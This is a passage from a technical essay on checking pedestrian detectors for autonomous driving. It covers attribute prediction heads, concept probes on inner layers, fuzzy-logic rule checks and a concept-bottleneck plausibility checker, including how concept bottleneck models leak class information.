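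For someone walking on a pavement, the leg score and the pedestrian score are both 5, and the detector appears to have found a person with legs. If the same person steps into the road, the leg score stays at 5 and the pedestrian score drops to 0. If everyone in a test set were on a pavement, the scores from the two prediction heads would match perfectly even though the heads are unrelated.

Both heads can also rely on the same shortcut. During training, every cell inside a pedestrian's box receives that person's attributes as its target, including cells that show only the ground beside the feet. The network can therefore learn to recognise "walking" partly from the road surface. Mordan and colleagues regard the use of context as a strength because it helps when pedestrians are only a few pixels wide, but it is a drawback for a reviewer because the attribute may agree with the detection only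 because both depend on the surroundings.

### Labels and small objects

"Walking" has no single definition. In JAAD it is a yes-or-no attribute, while in CAR it is one of several activities. Someone pausing with one foot forward could count as walking under one definition and standing under another. JAAD also consists of videos, but the detector processes one image at a time. If an annotator relied on movement, the label may reflect something that no single frame shows. Mori and colleagues note that driving datasets also define object classes inconsistently.

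To measure such disagreement, several people have to label the same objects. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) added attributes to six driving datasets, labelling over 90,000 people by age, sex, skin tone, group and means of transport, and over 50,000 vehicles by type, colour and type of car. They planned to have at least five annotators label the same samples, covering at least 6% of the total. Some earlier projects kept only objects on which annotators agreed, which produces cleaner labels but removes the ambiguous cases a detector will also encounter on the road.

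Even small label errors can distort the comparison of detections and attributes. If two annotators are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they agree on a yes-or-no attribute 90.5% of the time. If legs are visible on half of all pedestrians, 5% of the "legs visible" labels will be wrong. In a sample of 1,000 people with that label, a flawless "leg" output would therefore be counted as failing on 50, almost a third of the 160 failures in the invented example.

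Distant people are harder to label. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that annotators disagree considerably more about attributes such as skin tone when the image is small. The lowest size limit they considered for people was a box of 3,000 square pixels, about 39 pixels wide and 77 high. For vehicles it was 2,000 square pixels, because vehicle attributes stayed clear at smaller sizes. A detector that can report people as small as 640 square pixels will find many who are too small for reliable attribute labels, so a review based on attributes mostly covers people close to the car.

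People who are largely hidden raise the same difficulty. Mordan and colleagues did not train on pedestrians who were more than 75% hidden. Their detector still outputs attribute values for people whose attributes the annotators left blank, and it has no "cannot tell" output. Adding one would let a reviewer distinguish attributes that the network predicted to be absent from those that were not visible.

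### Joint training changes the detector

Training a detector to also predict attributes can improve it considerably. *Pedestrian Detection aided by Deep Learning Semantic Tasks* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2014) trained a network to tell pedestrians from lookalikes such as tree trunks and poles, and to predict nine attributes, including "hat", "backpack" and the direction the person is viewed from. Adding the attributes lowered the miss rate, averaged over several permitted rates of false positives, from 31.45% to 25.64%. Viewing direction alone lowered it to 28.20%, while "backpack" alone lowered it only to 30.44%.

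Tian and colleagues also separated the effect of the labels from that of extra images by adding 5,000 background patches from a dataset with labelled traffic lights. The miss rate fell to 30.85% when the patches were marked only as "not a pedestrian", and to 28.92% when they had their traffic-light labels.

Mordan and colleagues found no such benefit for detection. Average precision on the validation images was 68.2% when they trained the detector on boxes alone and 67.3% when they added all the attributes. On the test images, the figures were 71.1% and 70.4%. These small differences may be partly due to chance, but neither result suggests that the 31 extra attributes made the detector better at finding people.

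How engineers combine the losses can matter more than the attributes themselves. Adding many losses without scaling them makes the adjustments to the backbone so large that training becomes unstable. Mordan and colleagues therefore divided each loss's effect on the backbone by the square root of the number of losses and left the heads' adjustments unchanged. With 25 losses, each would have a fifth of its usual effect on the backbone. The scaling gave an average precision of 67.3%. With the same images and attributes, average precision fell to 54.3% when they let only one randomly chosen loss adjust the backbone for each training example.

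A detector trained with attribute heads is therefore different from one trained without them, and may miss different people even if its average precision is the same. If reviewers examine the version with attribute heads and the manufacturer releases the one without, the review may not apply to the released version. To avoid this, the manufacturer can release the version the reviewers examined, or the reviewers can leave the original detector unchanged and train probes on its activations.

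## Body parts read from a detector's inner layers

A reviewer can use probes to find out whether the inner layers of a finished detector carry information about legs or eyes. Gesina Schwalbe adapted this technique, called concept analysis, to object detectors in her 2022 University of Bamberg dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, which she wrote while working for the car supplier Continental. She wanted to test requirements that engineers can put into words, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", on detectors that output nothing about eyes.

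### How to train a probe

Schwalbe compared two methods from 2018. TCAV, by Been Kim and colleagues, takes all the activations of a layer at once and trains a linear classifier to decide whether the image contains the attribute. Net2Vec, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, treats each location separately and produces a mask showing where in the image the attribute appears. Schwalbe built on Net2Vec because its probes are far smaller than TCAV's and can locate a part.

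To train a probe for "leg", the reviewer first chooses a layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of cells, and each cell holds a list of activations that describe one region of the image.

The next step is to collect images with the legs marked. Schwalbe used MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked the joints of more than 150,000 people. She drew lines from hip to knee to ankle and treated the pixels under them as the leg.

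The reviewer then fits a linear map from activations to a score. For a cell with activations x₁ to x_C, the probe computes

leg score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every cell. Training adjusts them until the scores, enlarged to the size of the image, match the drawn legs as closely as possible. The list of weights is called the concept vector, and it gives the direction in which the activations shift when a leg is present.

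Finally, the reviewer measures agreement on images that the probe has not seen. Schwalbe used set IoU, which applies the overlap measure for boxes to a whole collection of masks:

set IoU = Σ |Mᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / Σ |Mᵢ ∪ Pᵢ|

Here Mᵢ is the drawn mask in image i, and Pᵢ is the set of pixels where the probe's score exceeds a threshold. If Mᵢ and Pᵢ share 300 of the 500 pixels they cover together in one image, and 20 of 140 in another, set IoU is 320/640, or 0.5. Averaging the two ratios would give only 0.37. The results differ because set IoU gives large, close-up legs more weight than small ones.

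The original Net2Vec scored below 0.05 on body parts, which a probe could achieve by marking every pixel as a leg. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) fixed this mainly by changing the training settings. It used a different optimisation method, batches of 8 images instead of 64, a learning rate ten times higher, and a loss that directly rewards overlap. It also dropped a step that kept only the strongest 0.5% of activations, which required holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once. Removing this step made no noticeable difference.

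### How well the probes read body parts

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, trained probes on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. For each body part, the table gives the set IoU at the best threshold and the block of layers the probe was attached to.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
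|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 (block 3) | 0.340 (block 5) |
| Arm | 0.330 (block 4) | 0.305 (block 6) |
| Leg | 0.326 (block 3) | 0.310 (block 5) |
| Ankle | 0.210 (block 3) | 0.142 (block 4) |
| Wrist | 0.184 (block 4) | 0.150 (block 6) |

If the drawn and predicted masks have the same total area, they share about half their pixels at a set IoU of 0.326 and about a quarter at 0.150. This overlap shows that the activations carry information about body parts, but the predicted masks are far from precise outlines.

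Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. Each leg is drawn as a line of uniform thickness, whatever the person is wearing. The thickness depends on an estimate of the person's height in pixels, which assumes adult proportions and a real height of 1.7 metres. The estimate is too high for children, so their eyes are drawn too large in the labels. Schwalbe calls the approximation inherently unfair and advises against using it to train models for critical applications.

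The scores also don't count false detections in images without the body part, because the researchers trained and tested each probe only on images that contained its part. A "leg" probe could respond to tree trunks in an empty street without lowering its score, so a reviewer should add street images without people to the test.

### Checking that related parts have related vectors

Schwalbe's first use for the probes is to compare their concept vectors. An arm and a leg are both limbs, so a detector that has learned about bodies should represent them more similarly than it does an arm and an eye. If the detector represented a backpack as part of the person's back, it might not account for the backpack moving separately.

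She measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as Brunner and colleagues did for their semantic distance. She tested Mask R-CNN and two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. Eyes differed most from the other parts, while hands were similar to arms and feet to legs. No pair had a negative similarity, which would have suggested that the network treated the two parts as mutually exclusive.

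The labels explain part of this pattern. MS COCO marks wrists and ankles rather than hands and feet, so Schwalbe used those joints. The drawn arm ends at the wrist and the drawn leg ends at the ankle, so many "hand" pixels are also "arm" pixels. Two probes with overlapping targets tend to have similar vectors whatever the network has learned about anatomy. Comparing parts whose masks don't overlap, such as arms and legs, avoids this problem.

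### Replacing the network with readable rules

Probes can also supply the inputs for a substitute model that a reviewer can read. Schwalbe developed this method with Johannes Rabold and Ute Schmid in 2020. The probes locate parts in each image, and a program turns the results into facts about which parts are present and where they are relative to one another. A second program uses inductive logic programming to search for logical rules that reproduce the network's answers from those facts. A rule for pedestrians might be "report a person if there is a head above a leg".

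The reviewer can check such rules against common sense. Schwalbe's example is a detector that recognises body parts but ignores their number and position, and so draws one box around two people. A rule that leaves out both the number and position of legs would be a sign of this fault.

Schwalbe reports high fidelity for these substitutes, meaning they usually give the same answer as the network. But two models can agree on nearly every test image for different reasons. The rules can also include only attributes for which someone has trained a probe. If the detector relies on pavement and the available probes cover only heads and legs, the program will look for a rule about heads and legs. That rule may match the detector's answers well as long as the people in the test images are standing on pavements. Training probes for likely shortcuts as well as body parts would at least allow the rules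 to include those shortcuts.

### Testing a rule with fuzzy truth values

Rules can also come from engineers instead of the network. Schwalbe and colleagues tested "heads and limbs belong to a person" at every pixel of an image. In its simplest form, the rule is

if body part, then person

The "body part" value combines the five probes for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. The "person" value is the confidence score of the box that covers the pixel, or 0 if there is no box. Ordinary logic would require a threshold to turn each value into true or false. Fuzzy logic keeps the values between 0 and 1 and replaces "or" and "if … then" with arithmetic. One of the versions they tested, product logic, uses

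A or B = A + B − A × B

if A then B = 1 − A + A × B

Suppose the probes give a pixel 0.8 for "leg", 0.5 for "ankle" and 0 for the other parts. The body part value is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If a box with a confidence of 0.95 covers the pixel, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955. If the only box has a confidence of 0.1, the truth value falls to 0.19. The alarm value is 1 minus the truth value:

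| Pixel (invented values) | Leg | Ankle | Body part | Person | Truth of rule | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg of a detected pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Leg of a missed pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Faint leg of a missed pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the faint leg, ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5 would treat both "leg" and "ankle" as false and detect no problem. Product logic, a type of fuzzy logic, combines the two weak signals instead. However, it treats them as independent, so it may count the same evidence twice when the two probes read similar activations.

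Single pixels are noisy, so the researchers averaged the alarm over squares of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in their images. They used the highest average as the image's alarm value. A leg with an alarm of 0.81 gives an average of 0.57 if it fills 70% of a square, but only 0.24 if it fills 30%. Thin limbs may be one reason the best alarm threshold was far from 0.5.

The probes cover the whole image, so this check can flag a pedestrian that the detector has drawn no box for, which an attribute output attached to boxes cannot do. The check also needs only one run of the detector, so it could work as a runtime monitor. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) uses a similar rule, "if head, then person", as an example of a check before release.

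### How many errors the rule found

The researchers tested the rule on 2,693 photographs. They counted an image as faulty if it contained a 33 × 33 pixel square in which at least half the pixels belonged to an annotated person but had not been assigned to anyone by the detector. They found that 27.7% were faulty. They conclude that a single rule can reveal a substantial share of a detector's errors.

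The image-level results are more modest. One measure is the area under the curve of errors caught against false alarms, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect check. With product logic, the rule scored about 0.63 on Mask R-CNN and 0.70 on EfficientDet.

A check that flags every image catches all the errors, so it is a useful baseline for the rule. On Mask R-CNN, with an error rate of 27.7%, this baseline's F1 score would be 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the rule at its best. For EfficientDet, the published scores suggest that about 58% of images were faulty. One of those scores, which gives recall much more weight than precision, was 0.993 for all six versions of the rule, exactly what flagging every image would produce at that rate. The baseline's F1 would then be about 0.73, compared with 0.755 for the best version of the rule.

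The paper highlights one setting for EfficientDet that catches at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. If 58% of the images are faulty, that is hardly better than flagging every image. Another setting is more useful to a reviewer because at least 95% of its alarms are correct, though it catches only about 10% of the faulty images.

Fuzzy logic helped most when the alarm threshold had not been tuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 was 0.42 with ordinary logic and 0.50 with product logic, a form of fuzzy logic. With the best threshold for each, the scores were 0.749 and 0.751. Calibrating the probes, so that a score of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, brought only small gains.

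Schwalbe and colleagues also averaged the rule's truth value over all the images to compare the detectors. With calibrated product logic, Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.977. Both scores are high because the rule is automatically true wherever the probes find no body part, as on an empty road. The traffic sign rules of Dankworth and colleagues had the same weakness. The shortfall from 1 is more informative. It is 0.023 for EfficientDet, about two and a half times Mask R-CNN's 0.009.

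A second rule, "a person should have a body part", flags possible false positives. False positives were rare, at 1.6% of cases for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet, so even a good check produces mostly false alarms. The best F1 scores with product logic were 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. The rule worked better on large boxes than on small ones. It could also wrongly flag a real person whose body parts are covered, such as a wheelchair user under a blanket and a rain cape. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy could make safety guarantees unfair.

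The most practical findings came from the images with the lowest scores. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object in front of a person split the visible body into pieces, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed some people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Each finding suggests what to add to the training data, such as more images of people partly hidden behind posts.

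### Readable does not mean used

The main objection is that a detector may not use what a probe can read, as in Huang and Chang's shape-counting network. The later layers may give no weight to the direction that represents legs, and this would not change the probe's score.

Another problem is that a powerful probe may learn the attribute from its own training. Early layers keep much of the detail in the image, so a large neural network attached to one and trained on thousands of marked legs could learn to find legs much as it would from the original photographs. A high score would then reflect what the probe had learned more than what the detector had learned.

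Schwalbe addresses this second problem by keeping the probe simple. A linear probe on a layer with 1,000 activations per cell has only 1,001 adjustable numbers and cannot combine activations in complicated ways. If it finds legs, the detector's own layers must have already extracted most of the information needed to recognize them. The detector may not use that information, however, and a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. In a small traffic sign classifier, Schwalbe found that a probe could distinguish a 3 from a 5 when it read a block of 4 × 3 cells, but not when it read a single cell, because each cell covered too little of the sign.

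Control tasks test whether a probe is learning too much by itself, by training the same kind of probe on labels that have no visible meaning. With driving videos, one could toss a coin for each pedestrian, label every frame of that person with the result, then train the probe on some of those frames and test it on the rest. The probe can succeed only by memorising individuals. If it scores 90% on legs and 52% on coin tosses, memorisation probably doesn't explain the leg score, but if it scores 88% on coin tosses, the 90% means little. A related control trains the probe on a copy of the detector with random weights. A much lower score there shows that training the detector made legs easier to read from its layers, but not that the detector needs them.

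Only an intervention tests use. Instead of painting out the legs, the reviewer can remove the leg information from the activations and run the remaining layers. If x is the list of activations in a cell and w is the concept vector, the altered activations are

x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) w

With x = (4, 3) and w = (0.6, 0.8), x·w is 4.8 and w·w is 1, so x′ = x − 4.8w = (1.12, −0.84). The product x′·w is 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish this cell from one without a leg. As a control, the reviewer makes an equally large change in a random direction. If removing the leg direction lowers the confidence score for the person much more than the random change does, the detector depends on something in the leg direction.

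The change may affect more than the leg reading. If the concept vector for "arm" is (0, 1), the same change lowers the arm reading from 3 to −0.84. Schwalbe's positive similarities between body parts make such side effects likely. Finding no change is also ambiguous, since the detector may hold a second copy of the leg information in another direction. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real image produces. Changing the image itself can reduce this problem.

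TCAV includes a milder version of this test, which calculates how much the output would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the concept vector. This avoids extreme activations, but it shows only the effect of a small change, and a detector may respond differently when a leg disappears completely. In 2021 Schwalbe left extending this method to Net2Vec's masks for future work, so her scores for body parts show that the information is readable, but not that the detectors use it.

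The rule check provides some evidence that readable information about body parts in a detector's activations is not always enough to produce a detection. When the check correctly flags a missed pedestrian, the probes have read a leg or an eye from the activations, but the detector has not reported a person.

### Whether probes give the same result twice

Interventions and comparisons both rely on the concept vector, so it matters whether a second training run would produce the same one. TCAV's inventors found that vectors for the same attribute can differ considerably between runs, and they discarded attributes whose vectors varied too much. Schwalbe points out that the variation may come from how the vector is fitted rather than from the attribute, because a few unusual examples can tilt the boundary between "leg" and "no leg".

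She therefore averages several probes after scaling each vector to length 1. Without scaling, a probe with large weights would dominate the average. For example, the plain average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the first vector, while the scaled average is (0.5, 0.5). The averaged probe performed at least as well as the individual probes did on average, and often slightly better.

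In her 2021 tests, the scores hardly varied when she trained each probe five times on different portions of the data. The vectors can still differ between runs, because several directions can separate legs from other pixels about equally well. A reviewer planning an intervention should repeat it with vectors from several runs and check that the confidence score falls each time.

The choice of layer also affects the result. In both detectors, "leg" and "arm" were most readable in different blocks, as the table shows. Later layers generally gave better scores, and the vectors for different parts were less similar there. Probing only one layer can therefore be misleading, and a reviewer should choose the layer using a separate set of images so that the choice doesn't inflate the final score.

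Schwalbe also tested whether networks represent the legs of near and distant people differently. She grouped people by their estimated height relative to the image into "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33). For probes trained on all sizes, scores differed between the groups only as much as she expected, given that set IoU penalises small objects. Probes trained on one size sometimes did worse, even on that size, than probes trained on all sizes, which suggests that the networks share much of the representation across sizes. In the best layers, the vector for each size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the "far" vector was the least similar.

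Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size. The evidence is weaker for detectors than for classifiers, because she trained the separate probes for each size only on two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. It also leaves out the smallest people. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall, about the smallest that Mordan and colleagues' detector can report, would have a relative height of 0.04 if their 961-pixel-wide image were padded to a square, as Schwalbe's images were. Her "far" group starts at five times that height.

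All these comparisons use probes on a fixed network. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, the same activations may represent something else, so the reviewer has to fit the probes again.

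## A second model that looks for parts in each detected box

A checker that doesn't use the detector's inner layers can stay the same when the manufacturer retrains the detector. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes one that receives only the camera image and the detector's boxes. For each box labeled "person", a second, much smaller network scores parts such as heads and legs, and the checker raises an alarm if those scores indicate a different class. The researchers, from Continental and the Technical University of Munich, designed it as a runtime monitor, but reviewers can also run it on a validation set before release.

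### From box to alarm

The program cuts the detected box out of the image and resizes it. A filter turns this crop into a single-channel image of edges. A ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, then scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. Three more layers compute the class from those ten scores alone, which makes this second model a concept bottleneck model. If its class differs from the detector's, the program raises an alarm.

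Suppose the detector reports a person where there is only a tree trunk. The checker might give "leg" a score of 0.4 and the other nine parts scores near zero, and so reject "person". An engineer can use these scores to make a first guess at what caused the detector's error.

The part labels come from Broden, a collection of general photographs. Labelling parts such as wheels and hands is expensive, so the researchers wanted to reuse these labels for driving. But street images differ from the Broden photographs in lighting, weather and camera, and the filter is meant to reduce the effect of this domain shift.

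The filter measures relative changes in brightness, so an edge looks the same when the light dims. If a trouser leg has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 20, the difference is 20. In half the light, the values are 20 and 10, and the difference is only 10. Dividing the difference by the average of the two values gives 0.67 in both cases. The filter has one adjustable number, the width of the blur it applies when finding edges. A wider blur suppresses more noise but keeps less detail. Training sets the width together with the rest of the network.

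Keser and colleagues also say that the filter rules out bias based on skin colour. That claim is too strong, because skin colour still affects how much a face contrasts with its background.

On clean Broden images, the filter lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.3% to 87.4% for people and from 91.4% to 90.3% for cars. The researchers then added nine kinds of disturbance to the images, each at the third of five strength levels. In simulated fog, accuracy on people fell to 34.6% without the filter but only to 84.7% with it. The filter helped least with snow and with shot noise (the grain that cameras produce in poor light), where accuracy on people was about 65%.

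The plain model's results are odd, though. Its accuracy on persons was between 33% and 35.3% under all nine disturbances, including simple changes in brightness and colour saturation. Such different disturbances should not lower accuracy to nearly the same level. Perhaps the plain model gave nearly the same answer for every disturbed image. The filter clearly prevented this failure, but a plain model trained on some disturbed images might have avoided it too, and the study did not test one.

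### What the alarms caught

The first test used YOLOv5, a general-purpose detector, on photographs from COCO. Keser and colleagues counted a box as a hallucination if it overlapped no labelled object of its class. Without fine-tuning, the alarms caught 4% of the about 3,000 person boxes counted as hallucinations and 12% of the car boxes counted as hallucinations. Only about one in five of the alarms on persons was correct.

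The researchers then looked at more than 50 of the hallucinations that the checker had missed. Most turned out to be labeling errors, such as a real person whom no annotator had boxed. The 4% figure therefore understates how well the checker works, but the researchers report only "most of more than 50", so the size of the understatement is unknown. If 80% of the missed cases were labeling errors and the roughly 120 caught ones were real, the checker would have caught about 17% of the real hallucinations.

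They also tested it on all false positives, including boxes that overlap a real object too little. They used COCO again, along with KITTI, a set of German street images on which the detector was SqueezeDet. To count as correct, a person's box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 and a car's box at least 0.7.

| Detector and images | Fine-tuned? | Object | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of false positives caught |
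|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | No | Person | 31% | 4% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | No | Car | 63% | 13% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | No | Pedestrian | 83% | 1% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | No | Car | 96% | 7% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Yes | Pedestrian | 72% | 95% |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Yes | Car | 81% | 56% |

Fine-tuning made a very large difference. The researchers randomly split KITTI into two halves of 3,731 images each. They ran SqueezeDet on the first half, marked each of its boxes as false or not, and continued training the checker on those crops. The results in the table come from the second half.

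The 95% for pedestrians is hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of SqueezeDet's pedestrian boxes that were false. If 72% were false, an alarm on every box would have been just as precise and would have caught every false one. The KITTI figures also cover only the dataset's "easy" objects, which are large and in full view. If frames from the same drive were in both the training and test halves, the checker may have trained on near-copies of its test images.

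Badly placed boxes were harder to recognise than hallucinations. In both datasets, the labelled boxes cover only the visible part of an object, so a crop that shows half a car may come from a correct box, if a van hides the other half, or from a misplaced one. These two cases can't be distinguished from the crop alone. Keser and colleagues suggest adding a small margin round the box so that the crop can also show the van.

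### Plausible boxes from a detector with a shortcut

The checker scores only the parts visible in each crop, so it cannot determine which features the detector has learned. If one detector depends on pedestrians' legs and another depends on the pavement under them, but both draw the same boxes, the checker receives the same crops and gives the same scores.

They can still provide indirect evidence. If the pavement detector also draws boxes on empty pavement, the checker should raise an alarm there, and a reviewer who sees a dozen such crops in a row will suspect the pavement. To confirm this, the reviewer still has to change the pavement and rerun the detector.

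The checker's main strength here is its independence, since an attribute head inside the detector can share the detector's mistakes. Even so, both networks may classify a shop-window dummy as a person, because it has a head, arms and a torso. Fine-tuning gave the best results in the table, but it weakens the independence that motivated a separate model, because the fine-tuned checker has learned from SqueezeDet's errors. After a major update to the detector, engineers would probably have to mark a new batch of errors and tune the checker again.

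Fine-tuning may also change what the part scores mean. The new labels recorded only whether a box was false, not which parts it contained. If fine-tuning adjusted the layers that score parts, a high "leg" score might no longer mean that the box contains a leg. The paper does not report part accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Class information hidden in the part scores

Concept bottleneck models are prone to leakage, in which attribute scores carry information about the class beyond the attributes themselves. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so yes-or-no answers for these attributes cannot separate them. But the network can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the layers that compute the class can use this difference to tell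 them apart.

The same could happen with people and shop-window dummies. A checker might give people 0.91 for "arm" and 0.94 for "leg", and give dummies 0.94 for "arm" and 0.91 for "leg". Every score correctly indicates that the part is visible, but the class depends only on which score is larger. An engineer who reads "arm, 0.91; leg, 0.94" as the reason for "person" would wrongly conclude that the checker chose that class because it found an arm and a leg.

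*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) puts a number on this:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the class, c the yes-or-no attributes, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty about the class. If half of the crops with visible arms and legs show people and half show dummies, the yes-or-no attributes leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the scores separate people from dummies perfectly, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 1 bit.

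How much information leaks depends partly on how the model is trained. *Concept Bottleneck Models* describes three methods. In independent training, the layers that compute the class learn from the true attributes. In sequential training, they learn from the scores of an already trained attribute network. In joint training, the attribute network and the class layers learn together, so errors in the class also adjust the attribute scores. Keser and colleagues chose joint training because it had performed best in that earlier work.

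Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong leakage with joint training. They graded arthritis in knee X-rays with models that used a single attribute score, and repeated this for each of ten attributes. Models given the attribute's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the attribute, while jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A score that held only the attribute could hardly predict the grade so much better than the attribute's true value. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values.

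The same researchers made heatmaps for bird photographs. In the heatmaps, the "wing pattern" score depended on the entire bird and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg, even with independent training. The researchers warn that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to this kind of model, so the heatmaps are weaker evidence than the X-ray errors.

Sequential training doesn't remove the problem either. In an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true answer to both was always no, and the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The "is a 4" score, for example, reflects how much an image resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles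 a 4 more than a 0 does.

Mahinpei and colleagues also showed that gaps in the list of attributes make leakage worse. They invented a task with three unrelated yes-or-no attributes in which the class was "yes" if at least two were true. A jointly trained model with scores for only two of the attributes separated the classes almost perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is guessing), although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. Information about the third attribute had leaked into the other two scores. A list of ten body and car parts is also incomplete, because none of them separates a person from a dummy.

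Leakage makes the checker's reasons for its alarms unreliable, even when the alarms are correct. It could also let the checker rely on a shortcut, for example if the "leg" score rises slightly whenever there is pavement at the bottom of the crop. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does not directly reduce accuracy, so ordinary testing will not reveal it. The paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true attributes and another on the predicted scores. If the second is better at predicting the class, the scores leak. Broden has the part labels this test requires, so engineers could run it on the driving checker, and should repeat it after fine-tuning.

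A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model uses its attributes to compute the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, 0.002 against 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, because that design computes the class from the image instead.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before computing the class. This usually lowers accuracy. To compensate, Havasi and colleagues built a model that predicts the attributes one after another, so that a "yes" for fur can rule out scales. They also added a few unnamed yes-or-no outputs, which can hold information that the named attributes lack. Engineers can compare predictions with and without these outputs to estimate what share of the relevant information the named attributes contain. A low share for the ten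 parts would be a reason to add more parts. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no attributes chosen at random can together reveal a good deal about an image.

Other researchers keep the scores and try to reduce leakage in them. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, obtain the scores with Monte-Carlo dropout, the repeated runs also used as a check on traffic signs. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for leakage during training, which reduced one measure of it by only about 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

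*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage will often make a model inaccurate, because attribute lists are nearly always incomplete. It calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its predictions still improve when a person corrects the attributes. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict the class well when all its attributes have their true values.

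Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that people rarely correct all the attributes, and that correcting only some can do harm. For example, the imaginary checker above labels a crop "person" because "leg" (0.94) scores higher than "arm" (0.91). An engineer sees the arm and correctly sets its score to 1, but "arm" now scores higher than "leg", so the label changes to "dummy". Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model is arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. They add a training penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which substantially reduced the harm in their experiments.

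This dispute matters little for the alarm, because nobody corrects part scores in a moving car. But it matters to a reviewer who sets "leg" to 0 to test whether the checker needs legs to recognise a person. If the scores are leaky, the label may change because setting "leg" to 0 also erased other information hidden in that score.

### Sorting a validation set

Before release, the checker's most practical use is helping people choose which boxes to look at first. The reviewer runs the detector and the checker on labelled images and sorts the detector's boxes into four groups.

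| Does the box match a label? | Alarm? | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ordinary correct detection | Look at a small random sample |
| Yes | Yes | Small, dark or mostly hidden object, or a detector that relies on the surroundings | Change the surroundings and run the detector again |
| No | No | Missing label or badly placed box | Check the label |
| No | Yes | Real false positive | Read the part scores and look for repeated causes |

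Correct boxes that raise an alarm are the most interesting when looking for shortcuts. The checker receives little beyond the object because the crop removes most of the scene, whereas the detector receives the whole image. If the detector found a person but the crop contains no recognisable part, the detector may have relied on the surroundings.

The number of alarms to review depends on the type of object. At its published rates, the fine-tuned checker would raise about 132 alarms for every 100 false pedestrian boxes on KITTI, with 37 of those alarms on correct boxes. For every 100 false car boxes, it would raise about 69 alarms, 13 of them on correct boxes, and would miss 44 of the false boxes.

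Keser and colleagues suggest using the third group to find labelling faults, which fits what they saw on COCO. The reviewer should also recheck some randomly chosen labels. If only labels that differ from both networks' outputs are rechecked, the corrections will tend to favour the networks, and the detector's score will rise partly for that reason.

### Objects without a box

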